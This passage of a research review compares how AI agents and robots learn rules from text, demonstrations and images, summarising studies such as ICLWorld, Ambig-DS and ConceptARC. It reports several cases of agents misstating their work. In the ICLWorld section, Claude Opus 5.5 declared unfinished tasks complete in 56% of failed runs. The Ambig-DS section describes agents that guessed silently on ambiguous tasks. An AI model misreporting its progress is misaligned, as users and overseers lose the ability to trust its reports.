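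The second experiment is closer to the mug example, because how people reached the goal mattered. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe.

| Measure | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
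| Average number of returns to the same square | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Entropy is higher when someone spreads their visits more evenly over the colours. People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it walked across several safe colours when plain white tiles would have worked, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. Total points did not differ detectably between doing and showing, so the detours were not just poor play.

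Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are doing the task rather than showing it. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the paths of people who were showing the task. A learner that ignores the difference between showing and doing can therefore still benefit from a teacher's demonstration, but it misses what the teacher chose to avoid.

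In the mug example, suppose that the front and back routes are the only ones, that the laptop and the front edge are equally likely explanations beforehand, and that α is 3. If one film of the front route is a lesson, a learner that mistakes it for ordinary behaviour gives the laptop explanation a 34% chance. A learner that knows it is a lesson gives 5%, because a teacher thinking of the laptop would almost certainly have gone round the back. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the person was only tidying up, 34% is the right answer, and a robot that assumes a lesson will wrongly give 5%. A robot that copies movements without inferring a reward has another problem with lessons, because it will also copy the teacher's loops.

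### When words teach better

People do not always design demonstrations so carefully. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired people online as teachers and learners in a game about collecting coloured shapes. The learner could not see which shapes earned a point and which lost one. Between rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. The simplest scoring rules depended on one feature, such as colour, and harder ones on combinations, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

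After ten rounds, learners gave the value of each of the eight kinds of shape. Those taught in words gave more correct answers, and their advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. Those who had watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, although the statistical evidence for this was weak (p = 0.045). A learner who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good. "Keep the mug away from the laptop unless the lid is closed" is one short sentence, but showing it takes films with the lid open and others with it closed, and the robot may still infer a simpler rule that ignores the lid.

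In a second experiment, Sumers, Ho and colleagues hid the colours and shapes from some teachers, who could see only where the good and bad objects were. Teaching in words became much less effective, while demonstrations worked as well as before. Three-quarters of the demonstrations achieved the highest possible score, which a teacher can do without knowing which features matter. Similarly, a person can steer a mug round a strange piece of equipment without knowing what to call it. To teach in words, a teacher needs features that both sides can perceive and name.

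*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern in artificial agents that developed their own ways of communicating. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks, and language worked better as the tasks became harder.

Precise words can still leave a lot out. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), an earlier experiment with humans, many teachers who used chat immediately named the most valuable objects, pink circles. They mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

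### Instructions and descriptions

How much a sentence leaves out also depends on whether it gives an action or a reason for choosing one. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues study this in *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), using a guide who advises mushroom pickers. Each mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures, which makes nine kinds. Its value is the value of its colour plus the value of its texture. A picker comes to a patch with three kinds and takes one. An instruction names a kind to take, such as spotted red. A description gives the value of one feature, such as −2 for blue.

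The guide chooses the message that will earn the picker the most:

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the reward the message should produce in the patch the guide can see, and U_future is the average reward it should produce across patches the guide cannot see. H, the horizon, is the number of choices the picker will make. Only the visible patch counts if H is 1, while the unseen patches have three-quarters of the weight if H is 4.

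Instructions did better at short horizons and descriptions at longer ones, because a description can help in more patches. Nine kinds of mushroom can form 84 different patches of three. Any one kind appears in only 28 of them, so a picker who follows an instruction literally has to choose at random in the other two-thirds. Knowing the value of spots helps in the 63 patches where only some of the mushrooms have spots. In one simulated case, a guide with a short horizon pointed the picker to the spotted red mushroom. With a long enough horizon, the guide gave the value of green, which made no difference in the visible patch but mattered most in other patches.

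A picker can also learn from the guide's choice of message. The model's "pragmatic listener" infers which feature values and horizon would have led a sensible guide to choose that message. It generalises cautiously from an instruction, which suggests that the guide was thinking about the visible patch, and more widely from a description, which suggests a longer horizon.

To test the model, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues asked people to act as guides for tourists who would visit one visible patch and zero, one or three unseen ones. After exclusions, they had 2,772 messages from 99 people. Participants preferred instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch, and descriptions when the tourist would also visit unseen ones. Of the 99 participants, 96 used both.

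The researchers then measured how well different listeners would choose in later patches after a single message. A literal listener earned 0.79 points per choice on average. The pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.94, while two that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91. A picker who knew the value of every feature would earn 1.75, so one message still left much of the reward function unknown. Pragmatic inference helped mainly with instructions, which give a literal listener the least to generalise from.

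Inferring the horizon also addresses the problem with the film of the front route, where the robot had to guess whether the person was teaching. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues cite earlier work that found it safest to assume the person is not teaching. They instead treat the speaker's horizon as unknown and use the message as evidence about it.

In these terms, "Carry the mug round the front" is an instruction, and it may be useless on a desk against a different wall. "No mug should ever be above the laptop" is a description that applies to both desks. A robot may therefore be right to infer a broader goal from the description than from the instruction, even though both are text. The boundary is less clear in ordinary speech, where "Never carry a mug over a laptop" is grammatically an order but applies as widely as the description.

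### Tasks with two readings

Some messages fit two rules equally well. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) includes such cases in AmbiBench, a benchmark in which people and models label sentences X or Y. If "The hawk is in the canyon" is an X and "The director is in the museum" is a Y, X could mark sentences about animals or sentences set outdoors. The label for "The hiker is in the meadow" would show which rule applies.

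People and models first saw two ambiguous examples with an instruction. When the instruction left out the category, people and many models scored about 50%, the best score possible from that evidence, except that every person correctly guessed a rule about negation. When the instruction named the category, people were perfect on all but one of the six tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close. Most other models did poorly even though the instruction gave them the answer.

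Next, the researchers withheld the category and supplied up to 20 labelled examples. After the first label, each new example has an even chance of separating the two rules, so after five examples an ideal reader would still be unsure one time in 16. A slightly older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, did better than the human participants on this test, but every model fell well short of the ideal reader.

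After further training on 272 ambiguous examples from four of the tasks, an older model, davinci, matched text-davinci-002 on the other two. Training on similar but unambiguous examples did not help. Davinci apparently learned from the ambiguous examples how to choose between two possible readings, and this carried over to features it had not seen in that training. The best models also struggled to name rules that they were applying correctly. In ICLWorld, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra could state the rules but usually failed the task.

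In a more practical test, Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two examples of commands that set up online storage for named employees. Both employees had Japanese names, and both commands chose a data centre in Japan. The examples didn't show whether the location should depend on the name. For employees with other names, the model sometimes switched to a data centre elsewhere, and it did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same origin as the new employee's almost eliminated the errors.

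Newer models face the same problem in longer tasks. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) altered 51 data-science tasks so that each dataset had two columns the person might want the agent to predict. In one task, they replaced "predict count" with "predict value", renamed the original column "val_1" and added a plausible decoy called "val_2". Agents running on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks and never mentioned the ambiguity.

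Even an ideal reader would be wrong about half the time if forced to guess, so those error rates aren't evidence of poor inference. The agents' mistake was to guess silently. When Stoisser and colleagues let the agents ask one question, the agents recovered much of the lost performance. But prompts that encouraged questions also led agents to ask about clear tasks, and prompts that were more cautious about asking led them to guess on ambiguous ones.

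Asking for clarification is not always right either, because context often supplies the missing detail. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a block-building game in *When Contextual Inference Fails*. After an instruction to stack three blue blocks, "two blocks" normally means two more blue ones. With one speaker, this kind of inference was always correct, and GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made it in 98%, 92% and 89% of cases, respectively. With a second speaker, the inference was correct in only 4 of 12 cases.

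A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. If asking guarantees a correct structure, the builder should ask whenever its chance of guessing correctly is below 75%. It should ask the unreliable speaker about every vague instruction and stop asking the reliable speaker once it knows that speaker is reliable. None of the models did this. GPT-5.1 asked almost nothing. Gemini averaged 11.75 questions per session to the reliable speaker and 12 to the unreliable one, and Claude averaged 8.5 and 9.5. In a separate version of the game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini reported less confidence with the unreliable speaker, so they had noticed the difference but did not use it when deciding whether to ask. Neither this study nor Ambig-DS tested the GPT-6 models, which may behave differently.

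### One goal in different words

A system can also misread a sentence that leaves nothing relevant open. *Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) tested three world-action models, which generate a robot's movements together with a prediction of what its cameras will see. In one task, the robot had to move a mustard bottle to the right of a box of raisins. One wording told it to move the bottle so that "the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box", and another so that "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle". Both name the same object to move and the same final arrangement.

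The researchers tested twelve such goals in simulation, each from eight starting positions. They repeated every trial from the same start with each wording, including a third, more concise one. Across all 864 runs, the robots reached the arrangement 12.2 percentage points more often when the sentence described the position of the object to be moved than when it described the position of the other object. That average understates the effect because three of the goals were already true before the robot moved, so they counted as successes under every wording. Without those three, the robots succeeded in 62 of 216 runs with the first wording and 31 of 216 with the second. For the mustard bottle, the figures were 20 of 24 and 2 of 24.

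The usually better wording sometimes did worse. When the goal was to have a cube behind a bowl, the robots succeeded once in 24 runs with that wording and 7 times with the other. But in at least one of those seven, the robot had moved the bowl instead of the cube. That run counted as a success, although the robot had not followed the instruction, because the scoring checked only the arrangement. In half of the runs that reached the right arrangement, the robot also undid it before the end.

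To find out whether the models had misinterpreted the sentences, Abbas and colleagues tested their language components separately on ten of the goals. The component from FLUX 3 Action interpreted all ten correctly in the easier wording but only four in the harder one. In all six errors it reversed the relation, for example by reading "right" as "left". The component from Cosmos3 Nano made no mistakes with text alone. When the researchers added pictures of the scene and descriptions of the camera views, its accuracy on the harder wording fell to 89.9%, even though the pictures did not change what the sentence meant. Abbas and colleagues caution that these tests do not prove why the robots failed. Nano never put the mustard bottle in the right place with the harder wording, although its language component interpreted that sentence correctly from text alone.

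These results set a baseline for comparing formats. A researcher who tests one sentence against one video might find a large gap and attribute it to the change of format, when a different sentence would have removed it. A fair comparison needs several wordings of the same goal, to show whether the gap between text and video is larger than the gap between wordings.

### A film and a sentence together

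A demonstration leaves open what matters, and a sentence often leaves open what it refers to, so each can supply some of what the other lacks. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues train a single reward function on demonstrations paired with sentences. The function's input is 19 numbers that give the position and rotation of the robot's gripper, the positions of the laptop and the person, and the height of the table. Their method has three steps.

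The first step is to clarify vague sentences. If the person says only "Stay away", the researchers give the language model GPT-5 that sentence, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. They ask it for a clearer command that would explain why the paths differ. If the demonstrated path makes a wide detour around the laptop, the answer should be "Stay away from the laptop". If several commands fit, the model returns all of them.

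GPT-4o then uses the clarified sentence to create the mask, a list that marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "Stay away from the laptop", the positions of the gripper and the laptop are relevant, but the person's position is not.

Finally, the program learns the reward function from the demonstrations, with a penalty for depending on anything irrelevant:

J = L_IRL + λ × Σ (1 − m_j) × |r(s with noise added to number j) − r(s)|

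L_IRL is small when the reward function makes the demonstrated paths probable. m_j is the mask's entry for number j, s is a state along the path, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", the penalty rises if moving the person changes the reward. This makes a film in which the path happens to pass close to the person less likely to teach the robot to stay near people.

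A simpler method would set the irrelevant numbers to zero before they reach the reward function. In the experiments, this worked well with correct masks but poorly with GPT-4o's imperfect ones, because errors in the mask removed information that the reward function needed. The penalty discourages the use of numbers marked irrelevant but still allows it, so the demonstrations can partly correct a bad mask.

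Hwang and colleagues compared their method, Masked IRL, with one that takes the sentence as an extra input but has no mask. They measured how often each learned reward function picked the better of two paths. Masked IRL did up to 15% better, and the unmasked method needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it.

The vague sentences expressed six simple preferences, such as staying close to the table, but left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5 recovered the intended command 76.4% of the time. After clarification, 71% of the numbers GPT-4o marked as relevant were relevant, up from 53%, though it also missed slightly more of the relevant ones. On new preferences, the full method picked the better path 21.4% more often than the method with neither masks nor clarified sentences.

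The researchers also tested the reward functions on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding a real robot arm. They used each function to choose a path and measured how far that path's true reward fell short of the best available. GPT-4o's masks reduced the shortfall by 44.8% compared with using no masks, and correct masks reduced it by 59.4%, so better masks would improve the results further.

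A mask cannot resolve every ambiguity in the mug example. The gripper's position stays relevant under "Stay away from the laptop", so the mask still permits a reward for following the front edge, which depends only on that position. To rule that reward out, the robot still needs films with the laptop in different places. Clarification can also fail. If a lamp blocked the shortest path during filming, the 19 numbers would not include it, and GPT-5 would probably attribute the detour to the table, the laptop or the person, the only options it has.

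## Agents taught the same rule by text and by video

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues used ICLWorld to compare teaching a rule by text with teaching it by video, the most direct test of this question on current models. They gave the same agent the same task, with the rule either written down or shown in a video of someone following it.

### One goal with three rules

ICLWorld has 160 tasks, 110 in web applications or on a computer desktop and 50 with a simulated two-armed robot. Each task combines one goal and one starting scene with three alternative rules, called A, B and C. A rule is a constraint, such as keeping the mug away from the laptop. In one task, the agent has to rewrite three customers' notification drafts and send them back. Rule A requires a lowercase first letter followed by capitals, rule B requires the opposite, and rule C requires a capital at the start of every word.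 In one robot task, the agent loads four blocks into a box, and each rule sets a different colour order.

An agent that acts out of habit can satisfy at most one of the three rules. Many of the rules are deliberately odd, which makes them hard to guess. When Liu and colleagues gave three of the models only the goal, the models succeeded in 3% to 8% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks.

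The agent learns the rule from either a written description or a video of a person applying it. The videos are screen recordings for the computer tasks and footage of human hands for the robot tasks. Nothing in them states the rule. The agent views each video as still frames, which it can look through any number of times. In nearly all tasks, it must then apply the rule to a new instance, such as different songs in a music library, or pastries when the video showed toy blocks. A program checks the final state against the rule.

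### Matching averages for the strongest models

Liu and colleagues tested six models on every task with rule C, once in each format. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Computer tasks, text | Computer tasks, video | Robot tasks, text | Robot tasks, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 77.3% | 24% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5% | 28.2% | 0% | 2% |
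| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6% | 29.1% | 6% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.2% | 24.5% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6% | 14.5% | 12% | 4% |

On the computer tasks, the two strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had scores with text and video that differed by no more than two points. Their 95% confidence intervals are wide, so text could still have a true advantage of about five points for both. The other four models all did better with text, by an average of 6.1 points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02).

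GPT-6 Astra's small average gap also reflects larger gaps in opposite directions that partly cancel out. It solved 32 of the 37 medium-difficulty computer tasks with text and 30 with video, but 19 of the 37 hard ones with text and 23 with video. The hard tasks are long workflows across several applications, and Liu and colleagues note that a video can show exactly what the output of such a workflow should look like. In the robot tasks, the strongest models' gaps are one or two tasks out of 50, too small to show that either format works better.

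### Rules that the result does not show

The choice between text and video mattered more for some kinds of rule than for others. Across all six models and both kinds of task, video did better for rules about formatting, arrangement and order, but by less than three points, which could easily be chance. Text did better by 4.5 points for rules about which items to select, by 7.9 for rules about which label each item gets, and by 9.6 for rules about which procedure to follow.

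A formatting rule is visible in the last frame of a video. If the person has renamed a document "r8 - Title", the agent can read the pattern off the screen. When the person selects items instead, the last frame shows which items they chose but not what those items had in common. In one ICLWorld task, the agent labels problems by difficulty, and one of the rules depends on whether a problem's ID number is odd or even. Suppose a video shows five labelled problems and the agent considers 20 irrelevant features, each with an even chance of matching any one label. A given feature has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five labels, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%. If a sentence mentions the ID number, the agent doesn't have to guess which feature matters.

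Much of the advantage of text for hidden criteria may therefore come from the sentence giving more information about the rule than the video does. Even an ideal agent would be surer of the rule after reading it. Liu and colleagues had a person complete every task before release, which shows that the tasks can be done, but not that the video alone identifies the rule. Procedure rules differ because the video does show the steps, but only partway through, so an agent that looks at too few frames could miss them.

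Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MMCL-Bench*, found the same weakness in tasks where models had to work out an unstated pattern from visual examples, such as how to classify leaves from labelled pictures. For each of six models, faulty reasoning about the examples caused at least half of the failures, and misreading the images caused a third or less. The models mainly struggled to infer the right pattern and apply it to a new case.

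The evidence from ICLWorld is strongest for procedure rules, although it covers only 19 tasks. The intervals for selection and labelling barely exclude zero, and Liu and colleagues did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. The two strongest models showed almost no overall gap, so the weaker ones probably account for most of the difference.

### Copying the actions or learning the rule

A robot that watches the mug film and then works at the same desk can succeed by repeating the hand's movements, without knowing anything about laptops. To detect such copying, Liu and colleagues ran 13 of the easy computer tasks twice, once in the exact situation shown in the video and once with a new instance. The counts below combine the runs within each group of models.

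| Models and format | Situation from the video | New instance |
|---|---|---|
| Two strongest, text | 21 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Two strongest, video | 26 of 26 | 23 of 26 |
| Four weaker, text | 30 of 52 | 28 of 52 |
| Four weaker, video | 44 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

Across all six models, the success rate on the new instances fell by 29.5 percentage points with video and by 1.3 with text. The weaker models accounted for 20 of the 23 successes lost with video. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from nine completed tasks to two. If the researchers had tested only the situation from the video, they would have concluded that all six models learned better from video than from text.

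Liu and colleagues conclude that the weaker models largely repeated the actions they saw. A model could also fail on a new instance because it inferred a rule that was too narrow, such as "choose the songs by this singer" when the person was choosing the shortest songs. The success rates don't show which explanation is right, but the agents' choices on the new instances might.

In a harder test, Liu and colleagues moved 37 computer tasks to applications with the same functions but a different layout and appearance, where repeating the same clicks would not work. The two strongest models' average success stayed the same with video and fell by 2.7 points with text. At least in the tasks they solved, these models must have learned something more general than a series of clicks.

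Robots trained specifically to imitate people show a similar limit. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, filmed people doing household and workplace tasks and then made the robot's scene progressively less like the film. Four models controlled a real robot after training on a few examples of each task. They succeeded in 42% of trials both when the scene matched the film and when the objects had moved, and in 39% when the robot had different objects of the same kind. When the robot had to use an object that works differently, such as a tap in place of a teapot for filling a cup, the success rate fell to 29%.

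One of the four, π0.5, takes language but not video, so it received a detailed caption that stated the purpose of the task. Its success still fell from 37% to 28% at the last step. Stating the purpose was not enough to prevent the drop, though the new object may also have been harder to handle.

In *UI-Mate*, the Tencent Hy Frontier Team (2026) tested an agent on 33 long office tasks with and without a recording of another agent completing the same task. The recording raised full success from 17.2% to 35.4%, but because it showed the exact task being tested, we can't tell whether the agent learned from it or copied it. The team also collected recordings of related but different tasks, which would test learning better, but has so far tried them only in a small pilot. In addition, a separate process converts each recording into a written list of subtasks and steps, and the agent receives this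 text instead of the raw recording.

### Knowing the rule and carrying it out

In ICLWorld, a model answers a multiple-choice question about the rule after watching the video and before acting. The question goes to a separate copy of the conversation, so answering it can't influence what the model does. Liu and colleagues report results for three models on all three versions of the rules.

GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks correctly but completed only 57.7% of those tasks. It answered 98% of the robot questions correctly but completed about 20% of the robot tasks. Other models showed the same pattern. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly but completed 5.9% of the tasks.

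In one run, GPT-6 Astra had to load four blocks into a box in the order shown in the film. It answered the question correctly and picked up the right block first, but the block didn't settle into its compartment. After trying several times to grasp it again, the agent gave up and reported that it couldn't correct the block's position. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs. Claude Opus 5.5 more often declared an unfinished task complete. It did so in 56% of its failed runs, which suggests that it misjudged what the cameras showed.

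These scores are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear, because a model that would never have thought of ID numbers may recognise the rule once "odd or even ID" appears among the options. The copy of the model that performs the task never sees those options, so it may act on a different rule. Liu and colleagues also report answers only for rules taught by video, so we can't tell from them whether the models understood text better.

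### What equal success leaves open

An agent can have the same average success rate with two formats while succeeding on different tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same outcome with text and video on 91% of the computer tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 84%. Combined with the success rates, these figures imply that Opus solved about five tasks only with text and five only with video, while Astra solved about eight only with text and ten only with video. Some of these differences may be chance, since an agent can succeed once and fail the next time with an identical message. Measuring how much is chance would require repeated runs in the same format.

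Success on the same task after text and after video doesn't show that the agent inferred the same rule from both, either. In a Minesweeper task, the agent has to open one safe square on each of three boards, and under rule C it must be the safe square closest to the upper-left corner. One model that received no rule opened the first safe square in reading order, which happened to satisfy rule C on all three boards. An agent could therefore learn "closest to the corner" from the text and "first in reading order" from the video and pass both times. Distinguishing the two rules would require a board on which they lead to different squares.

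Nor does failing in both formats show agreement, because the success rate treats following the wrong rule and clicking in the wrong place alike.

The comparison of text and video also covers only rule C. When taught by video, GPT-6 Astra solved 18 of a subset of 37 computer tasks under rule A, 18 under rule B and 28 under rule C. It solved 14 of the tasks under all three rules. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash did worst under rule C. Rules that fit a model's expectations may be easier to recognise in a video, so the gap between text and video could differ under rules A and B.

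### Other attempts at a matched comparison

*V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 342 tasks in 37 simple environments, mostly video games. For four models, the study varied both whether the agent received a video and whether it received detailed written rules. Every condition included brief rules about things a video can't show, such as step limits. The table gives average scores out of 100.

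| Model | Neither | Video | Detailed text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.2 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 29.9 | 37.0 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 30.7 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

On average, the video added 3.0 points and the detailed text added 3.8. For Seed 2.0 Lite, each added about seven points and using both added no more than that, which is consistent with both supplying the same useful information. These scores are weaker evidence about learning than those in ICLWorld, because the models had already learned a good deal about how to play. The two formats also overlap, because every video frame has a caption naming the action that produced it.

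Some videos made the agents play worse. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, models given a video sometimes misjudged which way the pole was leaning, while models without one could rely on what they knew of physics. Fan and colleagues also used a model to check how well three agents applied what the videos showed. The best agent successfully applied the game's rules in 77% of cases but the strategies of the person playing, such as when to move or which target to choose, in only 32%.

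In *MMCL-Bench*, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 24 tasks that they could express in words. It solved 9 with the original visual material, which included images and sequences of frames. It solved 15 when they added a written description of the new case but left the teaching material visual, and 18 when they also added the teaching material in words. Most of the improvement therefore came from describing the case to which the model had to apply the rule. The text was also cleaner than a direct transcription, so even the gain from 15 to 18 may not be due to the change of format.

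Online tutorials also allow a comparison, although they teach an agent how to use software, and a separate instruction gives the goal. In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an agent based on GPT-5 mini on 211 desktop tasks for which they had found relevant YouTube videos. The agent succeeded in 46.8% of tasks with no tutorial, 44.0% with written tutorials, 46.7% with video transcripts and 50.3% with processed videos. Processing a video meant inferring the clicks and typing from changes on the screen, dividing the video into short sequences and writing an objective for each. At each step, the agent could consult one sequence, including its screenshots.

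This result does not show that video is the better format, because the written tutorials came from different sources and may have covered different material. The agent also received the written tutorials as one document at every step, but only a short, relevant part of a video. When the researchers gave it a whole processed video instead, its success rate fell to 45.8%.

Comparing the processed videos with and without their screenshots is more informative. With only the written objectives and actions, success was 45.6%. The screenshots apparently supplied details that the written steps omitted, although the difference is only about ten tasks out of 211.

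### Watching people who are not teaching

In most of these studies, the person in the video is demonstrating the task. A household robot would also see people who are just going about their day. If someone takes several spice jars out of a drawer and later asks the robot to put everything back, the robot has to remember where each jar came from.

*WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with 3,000 videos of people moving objects on a table. Each came with an instruction that made sense only to someone who had watched the video. Vision-language models had to produce a plan made up of picking, placing, opening and closing, and a program checked where the plan would leave the objects. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a correct plan 36.8% of the time, compared with 97.1% for people. On tasks that required inferring an unstated intent, it scored 32.4% and people scored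 95.0%. Its lowest score was 18.0%, on tasks where the clue was a gesture or hand motion.

However, Gemini scored only 30.0% even when it just had to reproduce the person's sequence of actions, so inferring intent may not be the main obstacle. Longer plans also caused errors, with GPT-5.4's success rate falling from 36.7% on two-action plans to 7.2% on six-action plans. Its success rate also fell by 11 to 20 points when the instruction gave directions from the person's point of view instead of the camera's.

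Every WatchAct task combines a video with an instruction, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would infer the same intent from a written account of what the person did. If Gemini planned correctly from such an account, its problem would be following the video. If it still failed, the problem would be working out the intent or the plan.

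## The same problem presented as text and as a picture

Text and video seldom contain exactly the same information about a rule, but researchers can hold the information nearly constant by converting a problem from one format to another. For example, they can give a model a grid of coloured squares as an image or as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. The two versions are informationally equivalent in Simon's sense, so if a model infers different rules from them, the cause is probably how it reads them.

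### Grid puzzles as digits and as images

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares text and picture versions of the problems in ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles. Each puzzle demonstrates a rule with a few examples of a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and their designers meant them to be easy for people.

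The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In both formats, each model had to state the rule in words and write the finished grid as rows of digits. A grid counted as correct only if every cell was right. The table gives the success rates at medium reasoning effort, with and without access to Python.

| Model | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
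|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People, who saw only images, solved 73%. With Python, o3 could use image-processing libraries to recover the grid from the picture, which probably explains why it improved so much. Without Python, extra reasoning did not help it with images, and its success rate was 6.7% at low effort and 5.6% at medium.

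The image version is also a slightly harder task, because the model has to convert the colours into digits to write its answer, whereas people drew theirs in an editor. Models often got the size of the grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place or used the wrong digit for a colour. When the models could use Python, Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's image puzzles, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

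### Right rules behind wrong answers

The models' written rules suggest that they understood the puzzles they saw as images more often than their very low success rates indicate. The researchers read each rule and judged whether it captured the intended idea, fitted the examples without capturing that idea, or didn't fit the examples. The next table compares the rates of correct grids and intended rules for models with Python. For puzzles presented as text, the intended-rule figures combine the percentages that the study gives separately for right and wrong answers.

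| Model | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Intended rules, text | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 57% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 46% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 57% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were presented as images, o3's share of correct grids fell by 46 points, but its share of intended rules fell by only 17. In many puzzles it found the intended rule but still gave the wrong grid, either because it misread the new grid or because it made a mistake in writing the answer. Gemini showed the same pattern, but Claude's share of intended rules fell almost as far as its share of correct grids. Claude may have misread the examples so badly that it had little chance of finding the rule.

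The size of the answer also mattered. When the puzzles were shown as images, o3 solved 53% of the counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single row or column, and people solved 61%. o3 solved 23% of the "clean up" puzzles, where the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce the rest of the grid, and people solved 89%.

### A shortcut in the colour codes

In text, the success rates overestimate how well the models understood the puzzles. o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule with about 27% of its correct answers, compared with about 7% for people.

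In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Given the puzzle as text, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose an example has four shapes of equal size. From top to bottom, they are blue (code 1), green (3), yellow (4) and red (2). The intended rule removes blue and red because they are at the top and bottom. Gemini's rule also removes them, but because they have the lowest codes. Now suppose the new grid has yellow at the top, green at the bottom, and blue and red between them. The intended rule removes yellow and green, but Gemini's rule again removes blue and red, which it should keep.

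A shortcut of this kind can also produce the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. On a row with colours coded 2, 3, 5, both rules give 3. On a row coded 5, 2, 3, the intended answer is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 3. Both rules gave the same answer on the new grid in the actual puzzle, so Claude's answer counted as correct.

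The codes are arbitrary labels, so an ideal reader would ignore their numerical order. A model that sees only colours has no such order to sort by. The text version therefore makes it possible to learn an unintended rule that the image doesn't suggest, which is how modality-specific misgeneralization can arise. Confirming this in the Gemini case would also require knowing which rule Gemini infers from the image version of the same puzzle, ideally over several runs. The image version doesn't rule out the shortcut completely, because the model still has to answer in digits and the prompt lists the colours in the order of their codes.

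Models can take other shortcuts in both formats. When o3 answered correctly from images, 30% of its rules were unintended or wrong, slightly more than in text. For an image puzzle about extracting an object, it described a five-step procedure for finding the shortest repeating pattern across the rows and then down them. The rule worked on the examples but had nothing to do with objects. Across all the models, on average 30% of the rules that fitted the examples were unintended in text and 27% in images. Using images therefore doesn't seem to prevent shortcuts in general, even if it hides the ones that depend on digits.

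Beger and colleagues also tested whether digits matter by replacing them with symbols such as "!" and "?". They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each of two sets of puzzles, one from ARC-AGI-1, which ConceptARC is modelled on, and one from its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
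| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

Both versions are text and contain the same grids, so poor vision can't explain the drop. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the usual digits, and that it may rely on numerical shortcuts. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to process. Beger and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

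### How much the written rules can show

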